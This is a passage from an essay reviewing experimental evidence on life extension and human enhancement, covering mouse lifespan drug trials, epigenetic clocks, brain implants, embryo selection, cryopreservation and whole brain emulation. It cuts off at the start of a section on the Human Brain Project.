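The judges of the SENS Challenge had to rely on written arguments. Experiments give better evidence, but most life extension experiments use short-lived animals or quick surrogate measurements, and most enhancement experiments involve patients.

### Longevity escape velocity

Advocates of radical life extension often define success as longevity escape velocity, the point at which therapies add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year they live. Suppose a woman of 65 can expect 20 more years. If medicine adds 0.2 years to her life expectancy every year, she will have about 20 − 10 + 2 = 12 years left at 75. If it adds one year every year, she will still have 20, and if it adds 1.2, she will have 22. (This leaves out a small bonus for having survived to 75.)

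*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) expressed the idea through death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each year of age. A person's risk will therefore stay roughly level if medicine lowers the death rate at every age by 10% a year. A risk of 1% at 65 would normally grow to 2.6% by 75. It would grow to 2.1% if death rates fell by 2% a year, and would be slightly below 1% if they fell by 10% a year.

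About 0.4% of American 50-year-olds die each year. Even someone whose risk stayed at that level as they aged would have only a 2% chance of living from 50 to 1,000. When a critic raised this problem, de Grey agreed in Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005) that anyone hoping to reach 1,000 would need a much lower risk of death than today's 50-year-olds have.

De Grey hoped that early patients would live long enough to receive better treatments. He thought a first gain of 30% in healthy life would give researchers about 20 years to develop the next therapy. Evidence that escape velocity is near would therefore have to include a large first gain and signs that a second will follow in time.

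Several people have given dates for these hopes. An encyclopedia article, *Longevity escape velocity*, gives Kurzweil's latest date, and the Methuselah Foundation's *MPrize helped mice live longer. Now it’s humans’ turn* gives the goal for 2030.

| Who | Prediction or goal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Escape velocity within ten years | Failed |
| De Grey, 2004 | With enough funding, a high probability of tripling the remaining life of middle-aged mice within ten years | Not achieved, but the funding never came |
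| De Grey, 2004 | No effective human rejuvenation for at least 25 years, and possibly 100 | Correct so far |
| De Grey, 2021 | A 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036 | Open |
| Kurzweil, revised | Escape velocity between 2029 and 2035 | Open |
| Methuselah Foundation | "Make 90 the new 50 by 2030" | Open |

De Grey's prediction about mice was based on funding of perhaps $100 million a year, far more than his organisations ever had, so the missed date is weak evidence about the science. But he specified the result he expected, so others can compare it with what mouse experiments have achieved.

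### The Interventions Testing Program

The most reliable animal evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test the same drugs at the same time, in both sexes and in genetically varied mice. They use enough animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and they publish every result, including failures. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that 14 drugs or combinations have significantly lengthened life in at least one sex. The table gives the best gain in median lifespan for some of them.

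| Treatment | Usual use or source | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | Prevents rejection of transplanted organs | 23% | 26% |
| Acarbose | Diabetes | 22% | 5% |
| Rapamycin and acarbose | | 29% | 22% |
| 17α-estradiol | A weak form of oestrogen | 19% | None |
| Canagliflozin | Diabetes | 14% | None |
| Astaxanthin | A pigment in seafood | 12%, but a repeat failed | None |
| Captopril | High blood pressure | None | 4% |

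Only about 15% of the drugs accepted for testing work at the first dose, although experts propose them and reviewers screen them. Nine of the 14 successes helped only males. Canagliflozin even shortened females' lives when treatment began at 16 months, perhaps because old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males.

Rapamycin has the strongest support. *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, reports that at least twelve other groups have tested its effect on mouse lifespan. The drug works about as well when treatment starts in late middle age, which suggests that people might not have to start such a drug when young.

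The programme's results also give a rough idea of the pace of progress. In 2009 rapamycin lengthened life by 14% in females and 9% in males. Higher doses later raised these gains to 26% and 23%. Adding acarbose raised the male gain to 29% but did not help females further. No drug has yet produced a second large gain on top of the first, as de Grey's scenario requires.

### When the untreated mice die young

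A treatment can appear to lengthen life because the untreated mice did badly. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports an example. Treated males had similar median lifespans at two sites, 1,014 days in Texas and 987 in Michigan. But untreated males lived a median of only 676 days in Texas, against 790 in Michigan, so the gain was 50% in Texas and 25% in Michigan. The researchers suspected that something unknown had harmed the untreated mice in Texas. The 29% in the table excludes the Texas site.

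Most studies have only one site, so nobody would notice such a problem. *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies* found that even in well-documented experiments, the median lifespan of untreated males of one common strain ranged from 800 to 970 days, a difference of 21%. A successful treatment usually adds no more than 15%. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* compared 54 genetic studies and found larger gains where the untreated mice were short-lived. It also found that most of the genetic changes affected the risk of death at every age, not how fast that risk climbs with age, so a mouse can live longer without ageing more slowly.

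The largest claims of life extension are often the least certain. *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)* (Peto, 2025) collected 121 studies that reported longer life in mice or rats. The largest gain was 930 days, in male rats given the carbon molecule C60 in olive oil, and nobody has replicated it. Nine of the next ten best results involved a restricted diet or interference with growth hormone. Of the studies that claimed a longer maximum lifespan, 59% did not report statistical significance for it.

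### The mouse prize and the 1,000-mouse study

The longevity award, one of two in the Methuselah Mouse Prize (Mprize), required a researcher to beat the record for the oldest mouse, and doubling the record would have earned half the fund, according to The Scientist's *Old mice wanted*. Andrzej Bartke won with a mouse that lived 1,819 days. The mouse was a dwarf mutant, according to his university, the SIU School of Medicine, although the prize foundation's account credits a therapy. Its age shows how much one inherited mutation can extend life, but it isn't evidence about treating an adult. The age of a laboratory's oldest mouse also depends on luck and on how many mice the laboratory keeps.

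The second award, for rejuvenation, was closer to what patients need because treatment had to begin in middle age. Live Science's *First Methuselah Mouse Rejuvenation 'M Prize' Awarded* reports that Stephen Spindler won it by restricting the diet of mice from 19 months of age, which lengthened their lives by 15%.

De Grey's LEV Foundation has since tested his central claim that repairing several kinds of damage together will achieve more than any single treatment. The foundation now aims to add at least 12 months to both the mean and maximum lifespan of mice that normally live 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months of age. That would double their remaining life, a lower target than the tripling de Grey described in 2004.

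LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes the first study, which divided 1,000 mice aged about 19 months into ten groups of each sex. The groups received different combinations of rapamycin, stem cells from young donors, a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, and a drug meant to kill worn-out cells. The last mouse died on 12 February 2025. The foundation calls the result a "qualified win". The full combination raised average lifespan, but the oldest mice did not live much longer than usual, and the study missed its 12-month target.

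The result gives de Grey's approach only modest support. In males, all four treatments together did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study. In females, rapamycin alone did almost as well as all four, yet rapamycin is the only one of the four that changes metabolism instead of repairing damage. Females that received the other three treatments survived well for about a year, but their survival then fell to match that of the untreated group. The foundation concludes that damage returned after a single round of repair. That is plausible, but the foundation came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the drug against worn-out cells may not have worked at all when given by mouth.

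A second study would test the explanation by repeating the treatments in 2,000 mice. LEV Foundation had planned to start the study in the second half of 2025, but still needs about $5 million for it. If repeated repair lengthens life well beyond what rapamycin does alone, de Grey's programme will have produced a successful prediction in Lakatos's sense.

### From mice to people

About 80% of the mice in the Interventions Testing Program die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented cancer could look like a treatment for ageing. Rapamycin probably does more than that, because in one study of 22-month-old mice it reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue change, including changes in the heart and tendons. But rapamycin also suppresses the immune system, and because laboratory mice live in clean cages, mouse trials may understate the risk to people, who are exposed to infections every winter.

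Long-lived species may also have less to gain. De Grey himself argued that hunger triggers a survival response that adds about the same amount of time in every species, not the same percentage. A 25% gain is about seven months for a mouse and 20 years for a person. If he is right, drugs that imitate a restricted diet will disappoint people who expect the 20 years. Of two long studies of restricted diets in rhesus monkeys, one found longer lives and the other did not. The control monkeys in the first study were heavier than those in the second, so the restricted diet may only have prevented the effects of overeating.

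Trials in pet dogs are a useful step between mouse studies and human trials because the dogs share their owners' homes and receive good medical care. A trial called TRIAD is giving dogs either rapamycin or a placebo, and has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan if there is one. A clear success would be better evidence that rapamycin could extend human life than another mouse study would be.

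### Epigenetic clocks as surrogate endpoints

No company wants to wait decades for a result in humans, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which rely on DNA methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. The pattern of tags changes with age. To build a clock, researchers measure the tags in many people and let a computer find the weights that best predict something else about them:

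Clock score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + … + *bₖmₖ*

Here each *m* is the proportion of DNA copies that carry a tag at one site, and each *b* is a weight. The first clocks predicted people's age in years. A clock that did this perfectly would be useless for testing treatments, because it would give the same result for a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one. Later clocks predict other things, such as the risk of death (GrimAge) or how fast a person's health is declining (DunedinPACE).

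The later clocks do help predict survival. Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, followed 699 Italian adults for up to 24 years, during which 396 died. Among people of the same age and sex, those whose GrimAge was one standard deviation higher had a 38% higher death rate. For Horvath's clock, one of the first, the difference was 6%, which could be due to chance. For most clocks, people whose scores rose faster were also more likely to die, after adjustment for their starting scores.

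Measuring the effect of a treatment with an epigenetic clock is harder, because two tests of the same person can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years through technical noise alone. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown people getting younger, including one of an eight-week programme of diet, exercise and supplements. It applied 11 more clocks to each study, and none confirmed the original result. A researcher who tries 12 unrelated clocks on a useless treatment has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of finding at least one statistically significant change. Real clocks overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a positive result from one clock is still weak evidence.

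Some treatments change scores on many epigenetic clocks together. In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) applied 16 clocks to 51 studies of treatments and found that 19 treatments lowered the scores overall and five raised them. They say it is still unclear whether such changes mean longer or healthier lives. Some of the team work for TruDiagnostic, which sells clock tests.

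A treatment can change a clock's reading without affecting lifespan, because the tags the clock measures may be results of ageing rather than causes. Grey hair, for example, is a good predictor of death, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study which found that existing clocks were not especially rich in DNA sites that influence health and lifespan. Metformin, a diabetes drug, changed the readings of several clocks in people but did not lengthen the lives of mice in the Interventions Testing Program, so either the clocks or the mice are a poor guide to its effect on human lifespan.

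A drug can improve a measurement that predicts death and still kill patients. Irregular heartbeats predict death after a heart attack, so doctors once prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo around 1990, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Austad and colleagues, two of whom helped to run the mouse programme, propose measuring the rate of ageing instead. They compare a clock to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone, and look for a speedometer. Their candidates are changes that appear in nearly all long-lived mice, regardless of the cause of their longevity. In one test, a program trained on blood data from mice on four treatments predicted longer life for males on a fifth. This was a fair test because the training data did not include the fifth treatment.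 But the program also predicted longer lives for females on 17α-estradiol and canagliflozin, which do not lengthen females' lives. The researchers take this as a sign that both sexes share some of the changes, but it is a false positive if the program is used as a surrogate endpoint.

### Trials in people

Austad and colleagues state that no treatment has yet been proven to slow human ageing. The best-known proposal for a proper test is TAME, a trial that would give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 older people and record who develops any of several common diseases of old age. Its supporters agreed this outcome with the US drug regulator, but after nearly a decade they have not raised the roughly $50 million it would cost. Metformin is too cheap for a company to profit from the result. It may also no longer be the best drug to test, given its failure in mice.

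Smaller trials have mostly tested safety and short-term effects. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, just over 100 healthy people took low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. Rapamycin did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, which was the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain, but the trial measured many outcomes, so these improvements may be due to chance.

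The most ambitious approach to reach patients is partial cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its function and may form a tumour, so researchers now try to switch the genes on only briefly. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the first person received such a treatment in June 2026. The therapy, ER-100 from the Boston company Life Biosciences, delivers three of the four genes to the eye and omits the one most strongly linked to cancer. Patients then take a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on.

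In October the company reported on its first three patients, all with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They tolerated the lowest dose well, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026). 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) ("World's first human trial of cell rejuvenation achieves interim success") reports that two of the three showed early signs of improvement in field-of-vision tests, and that a safety committee has allowed the company to triple the dose.

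The safety result matters because many biologists feared tumours, but a few months is too short to rule them out. Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, since scores on visual field tests vary from day to day and improve with practice. Even a complete success would show only that doctors can restore one tissue, in an organ that is easy to reach and isolate. Treating a whole body would mean getting the genes into trillions of cells without changing any of them too much.

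### Trends in life expectancy

National statistics suggest that escape velocity is not getting closer by itself. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed in almost all of them. The paper concluded that, unless someone finds a way to slow ageing, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 this century.

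Life expectancy is rising more slowly in rich countries because they have already prevented most child deaths, and saving an 85-year-old adds only a few years. Between 2000 and 2019, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 37% for heart disease and 27% for cancer, yet life expectancy rose by only about two years. Austad and colleagues cite an estimate that eliminating all cancer after the age of 50 would lengthen the median life by 2 to 3%.

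Optimists sometimes misread the same figures. Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer* puts American life expectancy at 68.1 years in 1950, 76.8 in 2000 and 78.9 in 2019, and says the yearly gain has increased to 0.23 years. By these figures, the yearly gain fell from 0.17 years before 2000 to 0.11 afterwards.

De Grey replies that past trends cannot predict the effects of therapies that nobody has used yet. In Edge's *BOOTSTRAPPING OUR WAY TO AN AGELESS FUTURE* he compares ageing to flight, which people failed to achieve for centuries and then improved steadily once the first aeroplane flew. The reply is sound, and Olshansky's team makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing. But it also means that neither side can use the trend as evidence about such therapies. The slowdown does count against forecasts that extrapolate from gains in life expectancy, as Kurzweil's did in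 2001. Forecasts that rely on future therapies need evidence from trials instead, and nobody has yet shown that a therapy slows human ageing, which would be the equivalent of the first flight in de Grey's comparison.

### Brain implants

Brain implants have produced much clearer results, because a patient can show within minutes whether one works. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to speak or write, software turns the resulting brain activity into text. The table compares three American studies, each with one participant.

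| Study | What the person attempted | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 | Handwriting | 90 characters a minute (about 18 words) | 94% of characters |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Speech | 62 words a minute | 76% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Speech | About 32 words a minute | 97.5% of words |

Both speech systems had a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The improvement in accuracy from 76% to 97.5% matters more to a user than the lower speed, since a listener can hardly follow a sentence when one word in four is wrong. Some of the accuracy comes from a language model that picks the most likely sentence, so the figures measure the implant and the software together.

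Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so these implants restore part of a lost ability and do not exceed the normal range. Neuralink's first patient came closer to normal performance when moving a cursor. In 2024 the company reported that he selected targets at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory implant in people with epilepsy, which often damages memory. They recorded activity from the hippocampus, a brain area essential for memory, while participants did a memory task, then stimulated the area with patterns from successful attempts. Performance improved by about 35% compared with the same participants' results without stimulation. This looks like enhancement, but the implant may have made up for a memory deficit.

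A trial would show enhancement if healthy people with an implant beat their own best performance without it, and kept doing so for years. They should be allowed ordinary devices in the comparison, because an implant that is slower than a keyboard doesn't enhance someone who can type. Such a trial is hard to justify in healthy people while the implant requires brain surgery. The first sign of progress will be faster communication in patients, and the important threshold will be a patient who communicates faster than healthy people do.

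### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos and can choose which to implant. Some companies now rank embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or intelligence. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is approximately:

Gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × √½ × *SD*

*E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between the score and the trait is *r*, and *SD* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The factor √½ is there because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population.

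| Share of IQ differences the score explains (*r*²) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |

Choosing from ten embryos instead of five increases the gain by only a third, and few couples have ten that could lead to a birth. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the company Heliospect was promising more than six IQ points from ten embryos, which would require a score about as strong as the one in the table's second row.

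These calculations assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which is often untrue. Parents who carry variants associated with long education also tend to provide more books and money, so a score can predict schooling partly because it reflects the home. Embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help choose among them. Aysu Okbay and colleagues found in 2022 that only about half of the association between their score and years of education remained after they accounted for the parents' genes. If the same were true of an IQ score, the gain of 6.3 points would shrink to about three, though height scores lose much less.

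Karavani's team also checked the method in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families, compared with about a tenth expected by chance in families of around ten children.

Even a score that passes the test within families faces other objections. Most scores work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data come from them. Variants that raise one trait may also raise the risk of an illness. Children born now will grow up in different conditions from the adults whose data produced the scores. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that such tests were not yet appropriate for clinical use. Critics also worry about inequality and parents' expectations, and these concerns would apply even if the practice worked.

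A score that predicts differences between existing siblings is good evidence for embryo selection, but the direct test would be a trial in which clinics implant either the top-ranked embryo or a random one, and later test the children. If the true gain is three IQ points, researchers would need about 400 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and would have to wait until the children were old enough to test reliably. A positive result would show that selection raises the average, but not that it takes anyone past the normal human range, since siblings already differ by about 12 points on average.

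## Experiments on preserving and emulating brains

A trial of embryo selection would take decades but would produce a result. Nobody can yet run such a trial for cryonics or whole brain emulation, so researchers test the separate claims each plan depends on.

### The claims behind cryonics

Cryonics can work only if memory and character are stored in brain structures that outlast brain activity, if existing methods can preserve those structures, and if someone can later repair the brain or read the information in it.

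| Claim | Best evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting structures store memory | Patients remember their lives after operations that stop brain activity | Which structures hold a particular memory |
| Existing methods can preserve them | A pig's brain with its fine structure intact, and mouse brain tissue that worked again after storage at −140 °C | Equally good preservation in people who have died |
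| Someone can later repair or read the brain | One experiment on worms | Recovery of any memory from a preserved mammalian brain |

The first claim has good support. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. *Structural brain preservation* adds that some avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold also kept their memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes animal experiments with drugs that block protein production. The drugs disrupted a memory while it was forming but had no effect on recall six or more days after training.

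Long-term memory survives a pause in brain activity, but it is less clear what stores it. Many synapses, the connections between neurons, sit on tiny spines. In cold tissue these spines can disappear, then grow back in the same places when the tissue warms, so their visible shape can't be the only record of what an animal has learned.

### Organs and brain tissue that worked again

Ice destroys synapses, so researchers try to prevent it with vitrification. They replace much of the water in the tissue with chemicals called cryoprotectants, then cool the tissue so fast that the liquid hardens into a glass. The chemicals are toxic at high concentrations, and ice can still form during warming.

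Kidneys have survived vitrification, rewarming and transplantation. In 2009 Gregory Fahy and colleagues reported that a rabbit had lived for 48 days with a vitrified and rewarmed kidney as its only one. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days, warmed them evenly with magnetic nanoparticles and transplanted them into five rats, all of which survived to the end of the 30-day study.

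More recently, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) had success with brain tissue. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, they stored slices of mouse hippocampus about a third of a millimetre thick for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and sent signals to each other. The synapses could also still strengthen after intense stimulation, a change that most neuroscientists think is involved in learning. In one pathway, responses grew by 38% in the stored slices and 58% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven stored slices and eight fresh ones, the test could easily have missed a real loss.

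Whole mouse brains were much harder to preserve. The blood-brain barrier lets water out faster than it lets cryoprotectants in, and when the team raised the concentration gradually, the brains shrank to less than half their normal weight. A revised method limited the weight loss to about 30%, but only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and the electrical results come from those successes. The researchers cut the brains into slices before testing them, so they did not show that a whole brain could work again.

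Size is a further obstacle. The whole brains cooled at about 2.5 °C a second, about 50 times slower than the slices, and a human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's. German and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large organs. They also see limited implications for cryonics because their mice had not suffered the damage that occurs around an ordinary death. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports near-normal activity in human tissue, but organoids are small clumps of cells grown in a dish.

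The closest test of the whole chain used the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More, a prominent transhumanist, and Daniel Barranco taught worms to respond to a smell, vitrified and revived them, and found that they still responded. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated this, and that a result in an animal with about 300 neurons is weak evidence about one with 86 billion.

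### The Brain Preservation Prize

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth co-founded, offered a prize for preserving a whole mammalian brain well enough to trace its connections under an electron microscope. Fahy and Robert McIntyre, of the Californian company 21st Century Medicine, won the first stage in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the second in 2018 with a pig's. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, who studies brain wiring, judged the images.

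The winning method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, begins by pumping glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. This chemical bonds proteins to one another, which stops decay and holds the brain's structures in place. The team could then add cryoprotectant slowly, without the severe shrinkage seen in the mouse experiments, and cool the brain for long-term storage. But the same bonds stop the proteins from working, and no known treatment can undo them throughout a brain. Using this method therefore means giving up revival of the tissue to preserve its fine structure. That makes it a poor choice for someone who hopes to wake up in the same body, though it suits someone who hopes a future computer will run a copy of their brain.

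The prize-winning work showed under the microscope that the brain's structure had been preserved. It did not show that a memory could be read from that structure, or that the method would work as well in ordinary use. The laboratory could start applying the chemicals before the brain had deteriorated, whereas a cryonics patient's brain has usually gone without blood for some time.

### What neuroscientists expect

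Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, but respondents disagreed about how much detail someone would have to measure to read a memory. Asked whether a perfect static picture of a brain, including its molecules, would be enough to read at least one specific memory, 46% said yes and 32% said no.

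Respondents then estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved with the prize-winning method would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median probability of making an emulation that reproduced the animal's memories was 40%, or 62% if scientists had also recorded the living brain.

These figures show that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The survey's response rate was only 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists. The specialists' median estimate was 30%, against 50% for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports cryonics. The questions also assumed ideal preservation, which no cryonics patient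 can count on.

### Can anyone test a promise about future medicine?

Critics object that no experiment today could show that revival will fail, because supporters can answer any evidence of damage by saying that future technology will repair it.

Supporters reply that people can already test one claim in the promise, that the information survives. If microscopes showed that a method scrambled the connections between neurons, or if memory turned out to depend on something the method washes away, the method would be useless whatever doctors learned later. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare their questions to asking engineers whether data could be recovered from a powered-off hard drive.

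The reply is a good defence of research on preservation, but it gives less support to the promise made to patients. Engineers know how a hard drive stores data and have machines that can read it, but nobody knows the equivalent code for memory. A patient also needs preservation to start soon enough, the storage company to last, and the technology to arrive. If someone accepts the 41% and gives each of these even odds, the combined chance is 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5%, and that is for recovering some memories, not a whole person. The even odds are only an illustration, but any realistic estimate has to multiply several such numbers.

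### The 2008 roadmap for emulation

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a list of neurons, connections and their properties, and simulating the result on a computer. They also estimated the resolution, storage and computing power required at several levels of biological detail. Armstrong and colleagues praised the plan because, unlike most predictions about AI, it includes claims about the near and medium term that people can check.

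*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had happened since. The table combines its figures with newer results and the roadmap's estimates of computing power.

| Measure | At the time of the roadmap | Latest | Needed for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest complete wiring map | 302 neurons (worm) | 166,691 neurons (fly) | 86 billion neurons |
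| Cost of mapping one neuron | $16,500 (original worm map) | About $100 (young zebrafish) | Far less, since $100 each would come to $8.6 trillion |
| Neurons recorded at once by imaging | A few thousand | About a million (mouse) | Unknown |
| Operations a second on the fastest computer | 10¹⁵ | More than 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ with simple neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical properties |

Scanning and computing have advanced about as well as a supporter could have hoped. The FlyWire Consortium completed a map of a female fly's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691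 neurons. Januszewski and Jain call the male fly map the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone* (2026).

Brain mapping in mammals is still far behind. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced most of it, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. At $100 a neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, but mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young zebrafish's. Images of the whole brain would fill about a million terabytes.

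Interpretation is the weakest step, because an electron microscope shows where synapses are but reveals little about how strong they are or which chemicals they use. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording activity in living brains as a separate requirement. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while catching every signal. Researchers can slice and scan a dead brain for as long as they like, but they have to record a living one without harming it, so they may never record a whole mammalian brain in this detail. In that case, they would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

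### Flies in a computer

Wiring alone does contain a surprising amount of information. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain with identical, very simple neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. They set the strength of every connection with one rule:

Strength = *c* × (+1 or −1) × number of synapses

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. Nobody had trained the model to do this, so the result was good evidence for the idea that structure reveals function.

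In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems went much further. Andregg (2026), who runs the company, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body and that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but he did not say what the 91% measured. He acknowledged that the scan had not included the body, so the team could not trace the motor neurons, and that the model could not form long-term memories.

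Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the brain model, which ran for 15 milliseconds. The software then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom", which the simulated body's existing controllers could carry out. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard Shiu's earlier model was already a partial upload.

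In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly and trained the software between them until the fly walked. One reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm, and others asked for a comparison with random wiring. Even so, the result shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 review, conceded in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

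The male fly map prompted another round of videos in September, including one of a fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), the video's creator said the system had learned one track and could not play others. The new map may allow better experiments, because a model that includes the nerve cord no longer needs ready-made controllers to replace it.

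### The worm that nobody has emulated

A wiring map is probably not nearly enough to emulate a brain, judging by the worm *C. elegans*. Its nervous system is small, with 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand, but forty years later there is still no faithful emulation.

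The worm is harder to emulate than its small size suggests. Most of its neurons seem to send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes that simple models assume, and scientists have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. The original map combined parts of several animals and did not show how strongly one neuron affects another. The worm also bends constantly, which makes its neurons hard to follow. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each.

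Many signals also bypass the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, chemicals that can drift between neurons not connected by a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of neuropeptides.

Each existing model reproduces part of the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but in 2018 its body still sent no information back to its neurons. BAAIWorm added that feedback in 2024 and moved in a realistic zigzag. Another 2024 model, trained on recordings of 284 worms, could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds, but it did not simulate a body or behaviour.

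Zanichelli and colleagues blame the delay on poor tools and small, scattered projects, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Poor tools are a fair explanation for the first decades, since researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005. But the delay weakens the argument that emulation needs only hard work. Scanning became cheaper through steady engineering, as the roadmap expected, whereas interpretation may need a new idea. The next few years should help to decide between these explanations. If missing data are the problem, models of the worm should make better predictions as researchers add measurements like Randi's, but if they barely improve, the plan is flawed. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave median dates of 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

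### The Human Brain Project

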